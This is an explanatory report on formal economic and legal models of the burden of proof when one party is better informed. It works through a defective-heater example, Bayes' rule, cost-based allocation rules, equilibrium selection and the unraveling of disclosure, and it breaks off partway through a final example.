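# Who should have to prove it? Formal models of the burden of proof when one party is better informed

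## What is a burden of proof, and what goes into a model of one?

A burden of proof is a rule about who loses when the evidence on a disputed question is missing or indecisive. Any body that decides disputes on facts supplied by the parties needs such a rule. Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* lists courts, arbitration tribunals and firms with internal grievance procedures, and regulators who license products face the same problem. In American civil cases the burden usually lies with the plaintiff, the person who sues, but lawyers have long argued about the exceptions. Since the 1980s economists and legal scholars have also studied the question with formal models. They specify what each side knows, what evidence it can produce and at what cost, and then work out how people will behave under each possible rule.

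The hard cases are those in which one side knows far more than the other. Suppose a portable heater burns a user, who sues the manufacturer and claims that the heater was defective. The company tested the design before selling it and kept the records. The user has an injured hand and the remains of the heater, and the judge has only the evidence that the two sides present.

### Production, persuasion and the standard of proof

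"Burden of proof" covers several different rules. The U.S. Supreme Court, quoting a treatise, called it one of the "slipperiest" legal terms in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the duty to present evidence on a point or lose on it. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the decision-maker to accept a claim. In most civil cases the standard is "more likely than not" (the preponderance of the evidence), and in criminal cases it is "beyond a reasonable doubt".

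Authors use different terms for the same concepts. Parker (2007), in *Economics of Evidence and Proof*, calls the required degree of certainty the "burden of persuasion", while Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, calls it the "burden of proof". Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production, as this report does from here on. They treat the burden of persuasion as part of the standard of proof. If a plaintiff must show that a claim is more than 50 percent likely, the defendant wins at exactly 50 percent, so no separate tie-breaking rule is needed.

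Ties are rare, but the outcome of *Schaffer* depended on one. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, challenged the education plan that the public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, had drawn up for him. After a three-day hearing with ten witnesses and more than fifty exhibits, the administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the schools. A federal district court then put that burden on the schools. The administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. A Supreme Court majority later placed the burden on whichever side seeks relief, here the parents.

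### Why the standard does not decide who must produce

The burden of production can seem to follow from the standard of proof alone. Suppose the judge in the heater case must be more than 50 percent sure of a defect, and neither side produces any evidence. With no reason to prefer either story, the judge would put the chance of a defect at 50 percent and have to rule for the maker. The user would then bear the burden of production.

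Hay and Spier point out that this argument overlooks how the parties decide whether to produce evidence, which depends on what they expect the judge to do without it. Suppose the test record is perfectly reliable and settles whether the heater was defective. (Hay and Spier's own example is a videotape whose authenticity nobody disputes.) Both sides have a copy and know its contents, and both expect the judge to rule for the user if no record appears. The judge knows all of this except what is in the record. A maker with a clean record would produce it to avoid losing. So when the maker produces nothing, the judge can conclude that the heater was defective, with equal confidence whether the standard is 1 percent or 99 percent.

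If both sides instead expect the maker to win when no record appears, a user with a damning record would produce it, so the absence of a record now suggests that the heater is sound. The standard of proof is the same in both cases.

This argument depends on strong assumptions: the record is perfectly reliable, it costs little to present, and the judge knows that the parties have it. If the record might be wrong or might not exist, its absence is weaker evidence, and it matters again how high the standard of proof is. Hay and Spier also concede that the two rules are hard to separate in practice, because asking whether a party has produced enough to meet its burden comes close to asking how sure the judge should be. The narrower claim that neither rule follows from the other still holds. For example, a purely inquisitorial court, which gathers the evidence itself, has no burden of production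 to assign but still needs a standard of proof.

### The parts of a model

Every model begins with something the decision-maker cannot see. It may be a fact, such as a flaw in the heater's thermostat, or an act, such as the maker's decision to skip a safety test. The court's choice of rule does not affect a flaw in a heater already on sale, but it can affect how often makers skip tests, because a maker who expects to have to show the results may run them.

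A model also specifies each party's access to evidence and what that evidence costs. Hay assumes a single body of evidence that either supports the claim or defeats it. Both parties can present it, the court sees all of it or none, and presenting it costs less than the amount at stake. In other models, only one side has the evidence, or a party can present just the favorable part or forge evidence. In the heater case, the user can demand the maker's files through discovery, the procedure by which each side in an American lawsuit can require documents from the other. The user must then pay to search those files, which may contain nothing useful.

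The decision-maker is a judge, arbitrator or regulator who sees only what the parties put forward. The model must also contain a default, the result if nobody produces any evidence, which can decide who wins. Cleary (1959), in *Presuming and Pleading*, describes an English case from the First World War in which one underwriter had insured a ship against loss through hostilities and another had insured it against perils of the sea, except the consequences of hostilities. The ship was lost and nobody could say how. The court required the owners to prove hostilities to collect from the war insurer, but only the loss to collect from the marine insurer, which then had to prove the exception. The marine insurer could not prove it and had to pay.

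Defaults of this kind often come from accidents of drafting. Cleary compares two dog-bite statutes that each make owners liable, with some exceptions. Massachusetts judges read theirs as requiring the plaintiff, a child of two and a quarter, to prove that he had not been teasing the dog. In Kentucky a plaintiff had only to allege a bite from the defendant's dog, and the owner had to raise the exceptions. A default is still needed even when officials investigate thoroughly. A classroom problem that accompanies Cleary's essay imagines a country whose tribunal investigates every dispute itself and flips a coin when it remains uncertain. In the problem's invented figures, the coin decides 600 of 3,000 contract disputes in a year.

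The last part of a model is its goal. Hay and Spier look for the rule that makes litigation cheapest. Hay, working alone, adds the cost of wrong outcomes to the cost of the process. Wrong outcomes include both holding people liable who should not be and excusing people who should be, and Kaplow studies how the stringency of the standard determines the split between them. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way to influence what people do before any dispute arises, such as taking care or testing a product. These goals can conflict. Deciding the heater case by a coin toss would cost almost nothing, but it would produce the wrong verdict half the time and give the maker no reason to build a better heater.

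### Bayes' rule in odds form

Most of the models assume that the decision-maker learns from evidence according to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information. Let X be the claim that the heater had a faulty thermostat, and Y some piece of evidence. Then

prob(X given Y) = prob(Y given X) × prob(X) ÷ prob(Y)

and the same formula holds for "not X". Dividing one equation by the other removes prob(Y), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

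odds of X after seeing Y = [prob(Y given X) ÷ prob(Y given not X)] × odds of X before

The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose one in ten heaters that burn somebody has a faulty thermostat. The odds of a fault are then 1 to 9 before anyone inspects this one. An engineer opens it and finds fused contacts, which turn up in 60 percent of the heaters with a faulty thermostat and 5 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5 = 12, so the odds become 12 to 9, a probability of about 57 percent. That meets the "more likely than not" standard. A judge who had to be 90 percent sure (odds of 9 to 1) would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 81.

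Hay and Spier contrast two pieces of evidence against a surgeon. Careful surgeons almost never leave an implement inside a patient, so finding one there has a high likelihood ratio for carelessness. Some operations often fail even when the surgeon is careful, so a bad outcome from one of them has a likelihood ratio not much above 1 and is weak evidence of carelessness.

The starting odds cause as much trouble as the evidence, because they depend on which group one counts. In Cleary's example, most people pay their bills, so a bill picked at random has probably been paid. But creditors seldom sue over paid bills, so a bill in a lawsuit is probably unpaid. Cleary thought the litigated cases were the better group to use, and noticed that the law sometimes uses one group and sometimes the other for no apparent reason.

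### Equilibrium and commitment

The judge cannot work out what an absent record means from Bayes' rule alone, because that depends on what the parties would have done with each kind of record, and their choices depend on what they expect the judge to do. Modelers handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own.

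The heater case has two equilibria. In the first, the judge treats a missing record as a sign of a defect. The maker therefore produces a clean record and withholds a bad one, the user need not produce anything, and the judge's inference is correct. In the second, the judge treats a missing record as a sign that the heater was sound. The user therefore produces a bad record, the maker need not produce a clean one, and the judge's inference is again correct. Each equilibrium sustains itself, and the facts of the case don't determine which one occurs.

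Hay and Spier assume that a court can announce a burden of proof in advance and commit to it. In a footnote, they consider a judge who makes no such commitment and rules on what seems true at the end. The same patterns of behavior remain possible, so they suggest viewing the burden of proof as a way of selecting one equilibrium from several. Demougin and Fluet make a similar point in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, which studies courts that want to induce care when the evidence of care is imperfect. They find that the ordinary preponderance standard is consistent with an efficient result, but that inefficient equilibria can also arise. Directing courts on who bears the burden then helps coordinate everyone on a better equilibrium.

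Commitment to a rule matters more when the rule is meant to change behavior beforehand. Suppose a court has announced that any maker without test records will lose. A maker skips the tests, a heater burns someone, and neither side has a record to produce. If the judge still puts the chance of a faulty thermostat at one in ten, a verdict for the user is probably a mistake about this heater. But a judge who rules on belief alone will excuse the maker, and other makers who foresee that will have less reason to test. A judge who keeps to the announced rule accepts a likely error now so that other companies will run tests later. The assumption that a real decision-maker can keep to such a rule needs checking for each institution. Statutes and appeals bind a trial judge, but a regulator that can rewrite its own guidance may not be bound in the same way.

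### The maxim on special access

Long before anyone modeled cases like the heater, lawyers held that the party with special access to the facts should have to prove them. In a 1957 decision that Justice O'Connor quotes in *Schaffer*, the Supreme Court said that, as a matter of fairness, a litigant does not ordinarily have to establish facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". In *Wolf v. United Railways Co* (1911), the Missouri Court of Appeals gave the example of a man on trial for selling liquor without a license. He can produce the license if he has one, while the prosecutor would have to search the records of other public offices to show that none exists. American law students still learn the idea as possession of evidence, one of three Ps alongside policy and probabilities, as in Understanding Evidence's *Allocation of Burdens* (2018).

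Judges have never applied this rule in every case. The Supreme Court said in 1832 that it was "far from being universal", and a plaintiff who invokes it has to show that the defendant's access to the information really is special. In a shipping case reported in the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Admiralty* (2015), a federal appeals court refused to shift the burden because the defendant had no peculiar knowledge that the plaintiff lacked. The majority in *Schaffer* called the rule the parents' most plausible argument and rejected it on similar grounds. The schools had a natural advantage in information, but federal law gave parents the right to see every record on their child and to obtain an independent assessment at public expense if they disagreed with the schools' assessment.

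Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought that schools still had the advantage, because they know the full range of available programs and have experience with similar children, and most parents do not. She also argued that a district that must defend its plan will draw up a better one, and pointed out that Montgomery County had offered Brian a suitable placement only after the district court put the burden on the schools. One case cannot establish that the ruling caused the offer. The majority accepted that the burden might lead schools to spend more on preparing and defending their plans, but doubted that Congress wanted the money spent that way, given that a single hearing already cost a district roughly $8,000 to $12,000.

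The maxim puts the burden on the heater's maker, who ran the tests and has the files. Ordinary accident law usually puts it on the plaintiff. Cleary observed that a defendant normally knows more than anyone about his own wrongdoing, but the law still requires the plaintiff to prove it.

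## Which party can prove the point at the lowest expected cost?

Hay and Spier calculated which party should bear the burden of proof if a court wants to spend as little as possible on learning the truth. Their calculation often puts the burden on the party with worse access to the evidence. This conflicts with the maxim on special access, which seems to aim at saving money too, since the party that holds the records can prove its case cheaply.

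### Who produces what

Hay and Spier assume, as Hay does, that the evidence is conclusive, that either party can present it, that the court sees all of it or none, and that presenting it costs less than the amount at stake. They justify the all-or-nothing assumption by arguing that if one side shows a misleading selection, the other will supply the rest. They also assume that both parties know what the evidence contains.

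Suppose the user of the heater has the burden of proof. The maker should then produce nothing, whatever the user does. If the record shows a defect, producing it would either lose the case or add an expense to a case already lost. If the record shows no defect, the maker wins without it. Knowing this, the user expects the court to see a record that shows a defect only if she presents it. She therefore presents the record if it shows a defect and otherwise avoids the expense. This is the only equilibrium. If the maker has the burden instead, the roles reverse.

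In *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability*, Gómez (2001) works through the same game with an award of 10 and a cost of 2 for presenting the evidence.

| Burden on | Defendant at fault? | Who produces evidence | Plaintiff's gain | Defendant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Yes | Plaintiff | 8 | −10 |
| Plaintiff | No | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Defendant | Yes | Nobody | 10 | −10 |
| Defendant | No | Defendant | 0 | −2 |

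The verdict is correct in all four rows. The burden only determines whether somebody spends 2 to reach it, which happens when the burden falls on the party who is in the right. To avoid the expense every time, a court would have to put the burden on whoever is in the wrong, but as Gómez notes, a court that knew who that was would not need any evidence.

The game leaves out lawyers, who may know better than their clients how a court will read a document. In *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, Che and Severinov (2017) find that this expertise does not affect the outcome if lawyers disclose everything favorable. The expertise can help the client if legal advice is costly, or if a lawyer can credibly advise holding back some favorable evidence.

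### The cost rule

The court does not know who is in the right, but it can compare expected costs. Let X be the claim that the defendant was at fault, and Y whatever the court already knows when it assigns the burden. A plaintiff with the burden pays to present evidence only if X is true, and a defendant with the burden pays only if X is false. So the plaintiff should have the burden when

prob(X given Y) × plaintiff's cost < prob(not X given Y) × defendant's cost

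Suppose that one in ten heaters that burn somebody is defective, as in the earlier example, and that proof would cost the user $30,000 and the maker only $10,000. If the user has the burden, the expected cost is 0.1 × $30,000 = $3,000. If the maker has it, the expected cost is 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000. The user should have to prove the defect even though proof costs her three times as much, because she would have a defect to prove in only one case out of ten, while the maker would have to prove there was no defect in the other nine.

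The expected costs change if the court already knows that the heater's contacts had fused, which raised the probability of a defect to about 57 percent. They are now about $17,100 with the burden on the user and $4,300 with the burden on the maker, so the maker should bear the burden.

Bayes' rule separates the different reasons for an assignment. In the form that Gómez uses, the plaintiff should have the burden when

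[prob(Y given X) ÷ prob(Y given not X)] × [prob(X) ÷ prob(not X)] × [plaintiff's cost ÷ defendant's cost] < 1

The three factors in the product are the likelihood ratio of what the court already knows, the odds of fault before it knew that, and the ratio of the plaintiff's costs to the defendant's. Hay and Spier's example assumes that people take proper care 90 percent of the time and that the plaintiff's costs are 50 percent higher than the defendant's. The odds of fault are then 1 to 9 and the cost ratio is 1.5, so their product is one sixth. The plaintiff should therefore keep the burden unless the court's initial information is more than six times as likely after carelessness as after care.

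Better access to evidence affects this formula only by changing the cost ratio. With 90 percent compliance and no informative evidence about the particular accident, the plaintiff's costs would have to be more than nine times the defendant's for the burden to shift to the defendant. A gap that large is possible, but a court has to establish it, and knowing that the defendant holds the files isn't enough.

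Discovery makes the gap between the two sides' costs harder to measure, because the user's cost of proof then includes searching the maker's files. Even if the maker truthfully tells her that a file is useless, she has no reason to believe it and may pay to search it anyway. Hay and Spier think discovery will often make those costs roughly equal. Hay treats this as an empirical question that depends on whether a party can, in practice, hide the one important document among many others.

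### Accidents, receipts and taxes

Plaintiffs have the burden of proof on most issues, which fits Hay and Spier's formula if most people obey the law and the two sides' costs of proof are usually similar. Hay and Spier offer these conditions as a conjecture about what courts could plausibly believe, and don't measure either one.

The best-known exception is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Under this doctrine a defendant must show that he was careful if the accident is of a kind that generally results from carelessness, such as leaving a surgical implement inside a patient. American courts have applied it to exploding soft-drink bottles. Gómez describes a 1998 Spanish Supreme Court decision in favor of a man whose wife entered a Barcelona clinic for a bunion operation and died of tetanus a few days later. In each of these cases the likelihood ratio is high. Some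 courts also ask whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Exclusive control gives him better access to the evidence and makes it less likely that somebody else was to blame.

Gómez disputes the long-standing reasoning of Spanish courts that a person who creates a serious risk should have to prove that he took care. An activity is inherently dangerous, in Gómez's sense, if accidents happen fairly often even when people are careful, so an accident is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose that careless surgeons leave an implement behind 100 times as often as careful ones, while careless blasting causes accidents only 1.5 times as often as careful blasting. If one in ten surgeons and one in ten blasting companies are careless, the surgeon should have the burden even if proof costs him up to eleven times what it costs the patient. The blasting company should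 have it only if proof costs the victim more than six times what it costs the company. Gómez instead regards the danger as a reason for strict liability, under which businesses pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careful.

In other exceptions, the starting odds or the costs seem decisive. Courts presume that a posted letter arrived and that a person missing without explanation for seven years is dead, because such things are nearly always true. A warehouse that returns damaged goods must show that it was not careless, since only the warehouse knows what happened to them. A debtor who says he has paid must prove it, which is easy with a receipt, because otherwise the creditor would have to prove that no payment took place. The same goes for a defendant who says the plaintiff signed a release.

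Job discrimination cases combine several of these considerations. If women who lost their jobs can show that their employer treated similar men differently, the employer must come forward with evidence of another reason. Different treatment is more likely when there is discrimination, and the employer can produce evidence of its own motives more cheaply than the women can.

Courts disagree about who should have to prove contributory negligence, the defense that the victim was careless too. Hay and Spier suggest that the answer depends on the order in which a court hears the issues. An accident might be either side's fault, but once the plaintiff has shown that the defendant was careless, that explains the accident and makes it less likely that the plaintiff was also careless. The defendant should then have to prove the plaintiff's carelessness. This argument is weaker if the same witnesses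 saw both parties, because it is then cheaper to hear both issues at once.

These examples are a lenient test, because a rule with three adjustable ratios can fit almost any exception if nobody measures the ratios. Tax disputes are a harder test because the law changed after Hay and Spier wrote. In 1997 a taxpayer who contested a bill in the U.S. Tax Court generally had the burden of proof, which Hay and Spier explained by his better access to his own financial affairs. Congress changed the rule in 1998, although taxpayers' access to their own papers had not changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 3* records that Representative Traficant complained in the debate that ordinary taxpayers had less protection than accused mass murderers, an argument about fairness rather than the cost of evidence.

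Even so, the new provision keeps much of the old arrangement, because the taxpayer, who has better access to the evidence, still has to go first. According to Tax Notes' *Sec. 7491 Burden of proof*, the burden moves to the government only if the taxpayer introduces credible evidence, has substantiated the items in question as the tax code requires, and has kept the required records.

### Which disputes reach the court

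The assumption that 90 percent of people comply with the law describes the whole population, but courts see only people who have been sued. Hay shows that this difference can reverse the answer. Suppose that both sides know whether a claim is good and that every claim goes to trial. Nobody would then file a bad claim, because it would lose under either rule. Every claim in court would be good, so making plaintiffs prove their claims would be wasteful. If defendants had the burden instead, they would have no evidence to offer, plaintiffs would win, and nobody would spend anything on evidence.

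Hay also rejects the common argument that plaintiffs should have the burden because they are the ones who call on the courts. A defendant could have prevented the lawsuit by paying what the plaintiff demanded, so he is as responsible for it as she is.

Two features of real disputes bring back the case for putting the burden on plaintiffs, and the first is settlement. Suppose a good claim is worth 100 in court and presenting evidence costs either side 25. If the defendant has the burden, someone with a worthless claim can sue him and settle, because he would pay up to 25 to avoid the expense of clearing himself. If they split the difference, she collects 12.5. If the plaintiff has the burden, she has no reason to file a worthless claim. But a plaintiff with a good claim now faces the same expense and will settle for anything above 75, so splitting the difference gives her 87.5. Either way,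 the party in the right loses 12.5, so the choice again depends on which party is more likely to be in the right.

The two sides will also spend money haggling over the 25 that a settlement saves. Hay and Spier find that if the cost of haggling is proportional to the amount at issue, the best assignment of the burden of proof is the same as without settlement. Otherwise, it may differ.

The other feature is uncertainty, which matters more for the heater. Hay and Spier's user knows what the test record contains, and a real user does not. A party with the burden will present evidence only if

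estimated chance of success × amount at stake > cost of presenting the evidence

Suppose the user's injuries are worth $100,000, proof still costs her $30,000, and she knows only that one heater in ten is defective. Her expected recovery is $10,000, which is less than the cost of proof, so she gives up. So does everyone else in her position, including the one in ten whose heater was defective. The legal process costs nothing, but it produces the wrong result in a tenth of the cases.

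If the maker has the burden, every injured user will sue, since Hay assumes that filing a claim costs almost nothing. The maker knows its record and pays $10,000 to show it when it is clean, which is nine cases out of ten. The expected cost is $9,000, and the court makes no mistakes. The maker should therefore have the burden if leaving a victim of a defective heater uncompensated costs society more than $90,000, because a tenth of that is more than $9,000. The earlier calculation used the same probabilities and costs but assumed that both parties knew what was in the record, and it put the burden on the user.

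The cost of a mistake includes any weakening of the incentive to make safe heaters, which is hard to estimate. This problem does not arise in Hay and Spier's simpler model, because they find that the burden does not affect care if the legal standard of care is efficient. Gómez disputes that result.

Hay's full list has more considerations than the original formula. A court should be more reluctant to put the burden on a party if that party is more likely to be right, its evidence costs more, it has more to lose, or a mistaken ruling against it would do more harm. He uses the last two to explain why anyone who alleges fraud must prove it, because the accused may lose a reputation worth far more than the sum in dispute. The same reasoning favors the heater's maker, which may face many more lawsuits if one heater is found defective.

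Hay concludes that the plaintiff should bear the burden of proof in an ordinary dispute. Of all the car accidents and business quarrels that could lead to a lawsuit, probably only a small fraction involve a good claim. If defendants had the burden in all these cases, people would sue on very slim grounds, hoping to win by luck or collect a settlement.

### Choosing among equilibria

The cost comparison assumes that the court announces a burden of proof and keeps to it. Hay and Spier also suggest that a burden rule selects one of several equilibria. That idea already appears in Sobel's (1985) *Disclosure of evidence and resolution of disputes*, which models a game between two people who claim the same item.

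In Sobel's game, two people claim the same item. Each knows how strong his own claim is and can prove it at a cost. He can withhold evidence but can't distort it. The judge starts with a rough idea of both claims and awards the item to whoever seems to have the better one after seeing what they present. If the claimants must decide at the same time whether to present proof, there are typically two types of equilibrium. In one, each claimant has some chance of winning without proof. In the other, one of them wins only if he proves his claim, so he has the burden of proof. Sobel compared the social value of different rules and found that none was always best.

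Hay and Spier get a definite answer partly because they assume that the evidence is conclusive and the verdict is always correct, so the possible assignments of the burden differ only in litigation costs. Without those costs, their model gives no reason to prefer one assignment. *Preponderance of Evidence* sets litigation costs aside and looks for the rules that give people the strongest incentive to take care when the litigants have unequal access to evidence and may distort it. In that setting, the best assignment of the burden follows from the principle behind the standard of proof, a connection that Hay and Spier denied in their own setting.

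### Keeping weak cases out of court

Besides the parties' evidence, a lawsuit requires judges, courtrooms and sometimes juries, and the plaintiff does not pay their full cost. Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, explains the burden as a way of discouraging plaintiffs from using the courts' resources on cases that do not justify them.

Sanchirico first criticizes the usual view that the burden of proof is a rule for breaking ties. If a court's belief can take any value between 0 and 100 percent, it will almost never be exactly 50, so a tie-breaking rule would almost never matter. Requiring a probability somewhat above 50 percent would make the rule matter, but it would not explain why the law should prefer mistakes that hurt plaintiffs to mistakes that hurt defendants. Judges do sometimes declare a tie, as in the dispute over Brian Schaffer's schooling, presumably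 because they do not measure their beliefs so finely. His second criticism still applies in those cases.

His own explanation starts with an extreme case. A hearing costs $100,000 and establishes with certainty that the defendant owes the plaintiff $1. The court is right, but everyone would have been better off if it had never heard the case. A court learns whether a case was worth hearing only after it has paid for the hearing, but plaintiffs often know beforehand. So the court announces that plaintiffs will recover nothing if their cases were not worth hearing, and plaintiffs with such cases don't sue.

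To decide which cases are worth hearing, Sanchirico measures a court's mistake by the gap between what it awards and what the plaintiff should have received. Consider a claim that is worth either D or nothing. If, after the hearing, the court thinks the claim is valid with probability p, awarding D leaves an expected mistake of (1 − p) × D. Without a hearing the plaintiff would have received nothing, and the expected mistake would have been p × D. The hearing has therefore reduced the expected mistake by (2p − 1) × D. If the hearing cost c, it was worthwhile only if

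p > ½ + c ÷ (2D)

For a claim of $100,000 and a hearing that cost $20,000, the plaintiff should win only if the court is more than 60 percent sure. If the hearing cost $60,000, the threshold is 80 percent, and in the $1 case no degree of certainty is enough. As the cost falls toward zero, the threshold approaches the ordinary "more likely than not" standard.

Sanchirico's general rule covers claims of uncertain size and depends on how widely the court's beliefs are spread. Suppose a hearing costs $60,000 and leaves the court thinking that the right award is equally likely to be $90,000 or $110,000. The court awards $100,000, and the hearing has reduced the expected mistake from $100,000 to $10,000. If the court instead thinks the right award is equally likely to be $40,000 or $160,000, its best estimate is still $100,000, but the expected mistake falls only to $60,000. That $40,000 gain is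 less than the cost of the hearing, so the plaintiff receives nothing.

Once the second hearing is over, its costs have already been spent, and the court would do better to award its best estimate. Plaintiffs who foresee this will sue anyway, so the filter works only if the court can commit to awarding nothing to some deserving plaintiffs. Sanchirico finds such a commitment plausible for courts, which are governed by procedure and precedent.

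The filter still works when most cases settle. Settling spares the parties the cost of a trial, so more disputes are worth bringing, and the required certainty falls to match the cost of filing and negotiation. But the award at trial has to rise, because a plaintiff will settle for the expected award minus what a trial would cost her. In the version of the model where the defendant makes a single offer, the court therefore adds her trial costs to its best estimate.

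Sanchirico's model only partly matches actual law. As in the model, plaintiffs have to reach a threshold, and a plaintiff who passes it easily receives no more than one who barely passes. But the model's threshold rises with the cost of the process and falls with the size of the claim, and Sanchirico acknowledges that courts do not seem to vary theirs this way.

The model also assumes that plaintiffs can predict what the court will believe. Sanchirico leaves for later work the case in which they are unsure but still know more than the court. The heater's user may not know more than the court. If she cannot tell a defective heater from a sound one without the maker's records, the announcement will discourage good claims along with bad ones. The filter is better suited to proceedings that the informed party starts, as when a manufacturer applies for a license. An applicant that knows its test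 results are weak, and that weak results will not earn a license, has a reason not to apply.

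## What can be concluded when the informed party stays silent?

In Hay and Spier's model, the judge can draw a conclusion from a missing record because both sides have a copy, but in many disputes only the informed party has one. If the heater's maker has the test results and doesn't produce them, the judge may suspect they are bad, reasoning that the maker would have shown good ones. Economists worked out this reasoning in the early 1980s for sellers and buyers, and later found several reasons why it often fails.

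### How silence can reveal everything

Suppose a laboratory gives each heater model a safety score from 1 to 10, with all ten scores equally likely. The maker learns the score and can either publish the certificate for free or say nothing, but it cannot forge a certificate. Buyers know that the maker has a score, and together they will pay $1 million for the product line for each point they expect the score to be.

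If no maker published, buyers would expect the average score of 5.5 and pay $5.5 million, so makers with a 6 or more would earn more by publishing. Once they do, a silent maker must have a score between 1 and 5. Those scores average 3, so makers with a 4 or a 5 publish too. The scores still hidden then average 2, and the maker with a 3 publishes. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, and the maker with a 2 publishes. Only the maker with a 1 stays silent, so buyers can infer its score. Economists call this unraveling.

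Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box as containing at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A vague statement therefore gains the seller nothing. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year.

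Grossman asked whether a law requiring sellers to disclose would add anything to a law against lying. He thought it fairly obvious that it would not in a competitive market, where good sellers would separate themselves from bad ones, so he concentrated on a monopolist with no repeat customers. Even that seller discloses everything, so the disclosure law is unnecessary.

The result holds only if somebody can check the claims later at almost no cost. A claim about a diamond's weight meets this condition, but a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers does not, since nobody can say what "best" means. For qualities that are hard to check, Grossman considered warranties against an event that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. A buyer who dislikes risk values a complete warranty, and a monopolist can charge her its full value. If he offers less, she concludes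 that he is trying to profit at her expense and refuses to buy. Withholding a warranty then has the same effect as withholding a certificate.

Unraveling takes only one step in a court that must answer yes or no. Suppose the law treats any heater with a score below 4 as defective, and everyone expects a silent maker to lose. Makers with a 4 or more show their certificates, so the judge can be sure that a silent maker has a 3 or less.

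Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1986 that a judge does not have to interpret silence when both sides hold the evidence and can show it for free. Any record that settles the case must favor one of the two parties, and that party will present it. Even a judge who believes every genuine document and infers nothing from a missing one will therefore learn the truth. If only the maker has the record, the user cannot present the unfavorable results, and the outcome depends on how the judge interprets the maker's silence.

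### The silent party may have nothing to show

Company managers often withhold information that shareholders want, such as a forecast of next year's earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why they do so even when publishing it would change the share price without harming the company's future earnings. One explanation he gives is that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has any information to disclose.

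The heater example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that only 80 percent of makers have a score and that buyers cannot tell which ones do. A maker without a score cannot prove that it has none. If makers with a 1, 2 or 3 stay silent, the silent group contains these makers, who are 24 percent of the total and average 2, and the makers without a score, who are 20 percent of the total and average 5.5. The average for the whole group is

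(0.24 × 2 + 0.20 × 5.5) ÷ 0.44 ≈ 3.6

A maker with a 3 does better by staying silent and one with a 4 by publishing, so this is an equilibrium. The same calculation for other shares gives the following results.

| Makers that have a score | Scores they withhold | Buyers' estimate for a silent maker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 5 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 4 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 1 to 3 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 1 and 2 | 2.3 |
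| 100% | 1 | 1.0 |

Full unraveling therefore requires near certainty that the silent party has evidence. Even at a 95 percent probability, buyers think a silent maker's heater is more than twice as good as the worst one. This uncertainty hurts makers without a score. At 80 percent, their heaters are worth $5.5 million on average but sell for $3.6 million, the same price as the worst heater on the market.

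*Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (Shavell, 1989) models a similar pattern in lawsuits where plaintiffs know better than the defendant what a court would award them. Plaintiffs who expect an award below a certain level stay silent. Those who expect more disclose their information, if they can, and settle for more than they would have received by staying silent.

### Disclosure may cost too much

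Publishing may require an expensive audit or reveal the thermostat's design to competitors. Suppose that publishing costs the maker $2 million and that every maker again has a score. In one equilibrium, makers with scores from 1 to 4 stay silent, and buyers expect an average score of 2.5 from them. A maker with a 5 keeps $3 million after paying to publish, which is more than the $2.5 million it would get by staying silent. A maker with a 4 would keep only $2 million, so it doesn't publish. Buyers therefore can't tell which silent makers sell mediocre heaters and which sell dangerous ones.

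A maker that faces a $5,000 claim will not spend $10,000 to prove in court that its heater is sound, so the judge cannot infer from its silence that the heater is defective.

### The audience may not be suspicious enough

Unraveling also requires buyers or judges who treat silence as a bad sign. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one. The sender always knew the number, could not lie about it and paid nothing to report it, so the game excluded the other explanations for silence.

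In an experiment by Jin and her colleagues, senders reported favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. They withheld more when they expected receivers to guess high after silence, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers overestimated the hidden numbers and acted on that belief. This lack of skepticism appeared among players who did not receive repeated feedback about their guesses.

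Receivers' mistakes about silent senders are not random. For any guess above the minimum, the senders who benefit from silence are those with numbers below the guess. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender is silent. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then stay silent, the hidden numbers average 1.5, and the guess is one point too high. If receivers guess 3.5, senders with a 3 also stay silent, the hidden numbers average 2, and the error grows to 1.5.

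A laboratory game with small payments is limited evidence about courts. The finding about feedback is still a concern for jury trials, because a juror usually decides one case and never learns what the missing record contained. A regulator that reviews hundreds of products has more chances to learn. Announcing the burden of proof helps jurors because, once they are told that a silent maker loses, they don't have to infer anything from its silence.

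### When either side may lack evidence

In the examples so far, only one side could have evidence. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin 1994), both sides can submit evidence to an arbitrator, who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify what the parties submit but not how much each of them knows, so unraveling fails. Shin found a class of equilibria in which the arbitrator can still decide by a simple rule, assigning a probability to each possible amount, adjusted for how well informed each party is likely to be.

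The adjustment is easiest to see with a yes-or-no claim. Suppose 100 users sue over burns and half of the claims are true. The plaintiff has proof of a true claim with probability 0.3, and the defendant has disproof of a false claim with probability 0.8. Everyone who has favorable evidence presents it.

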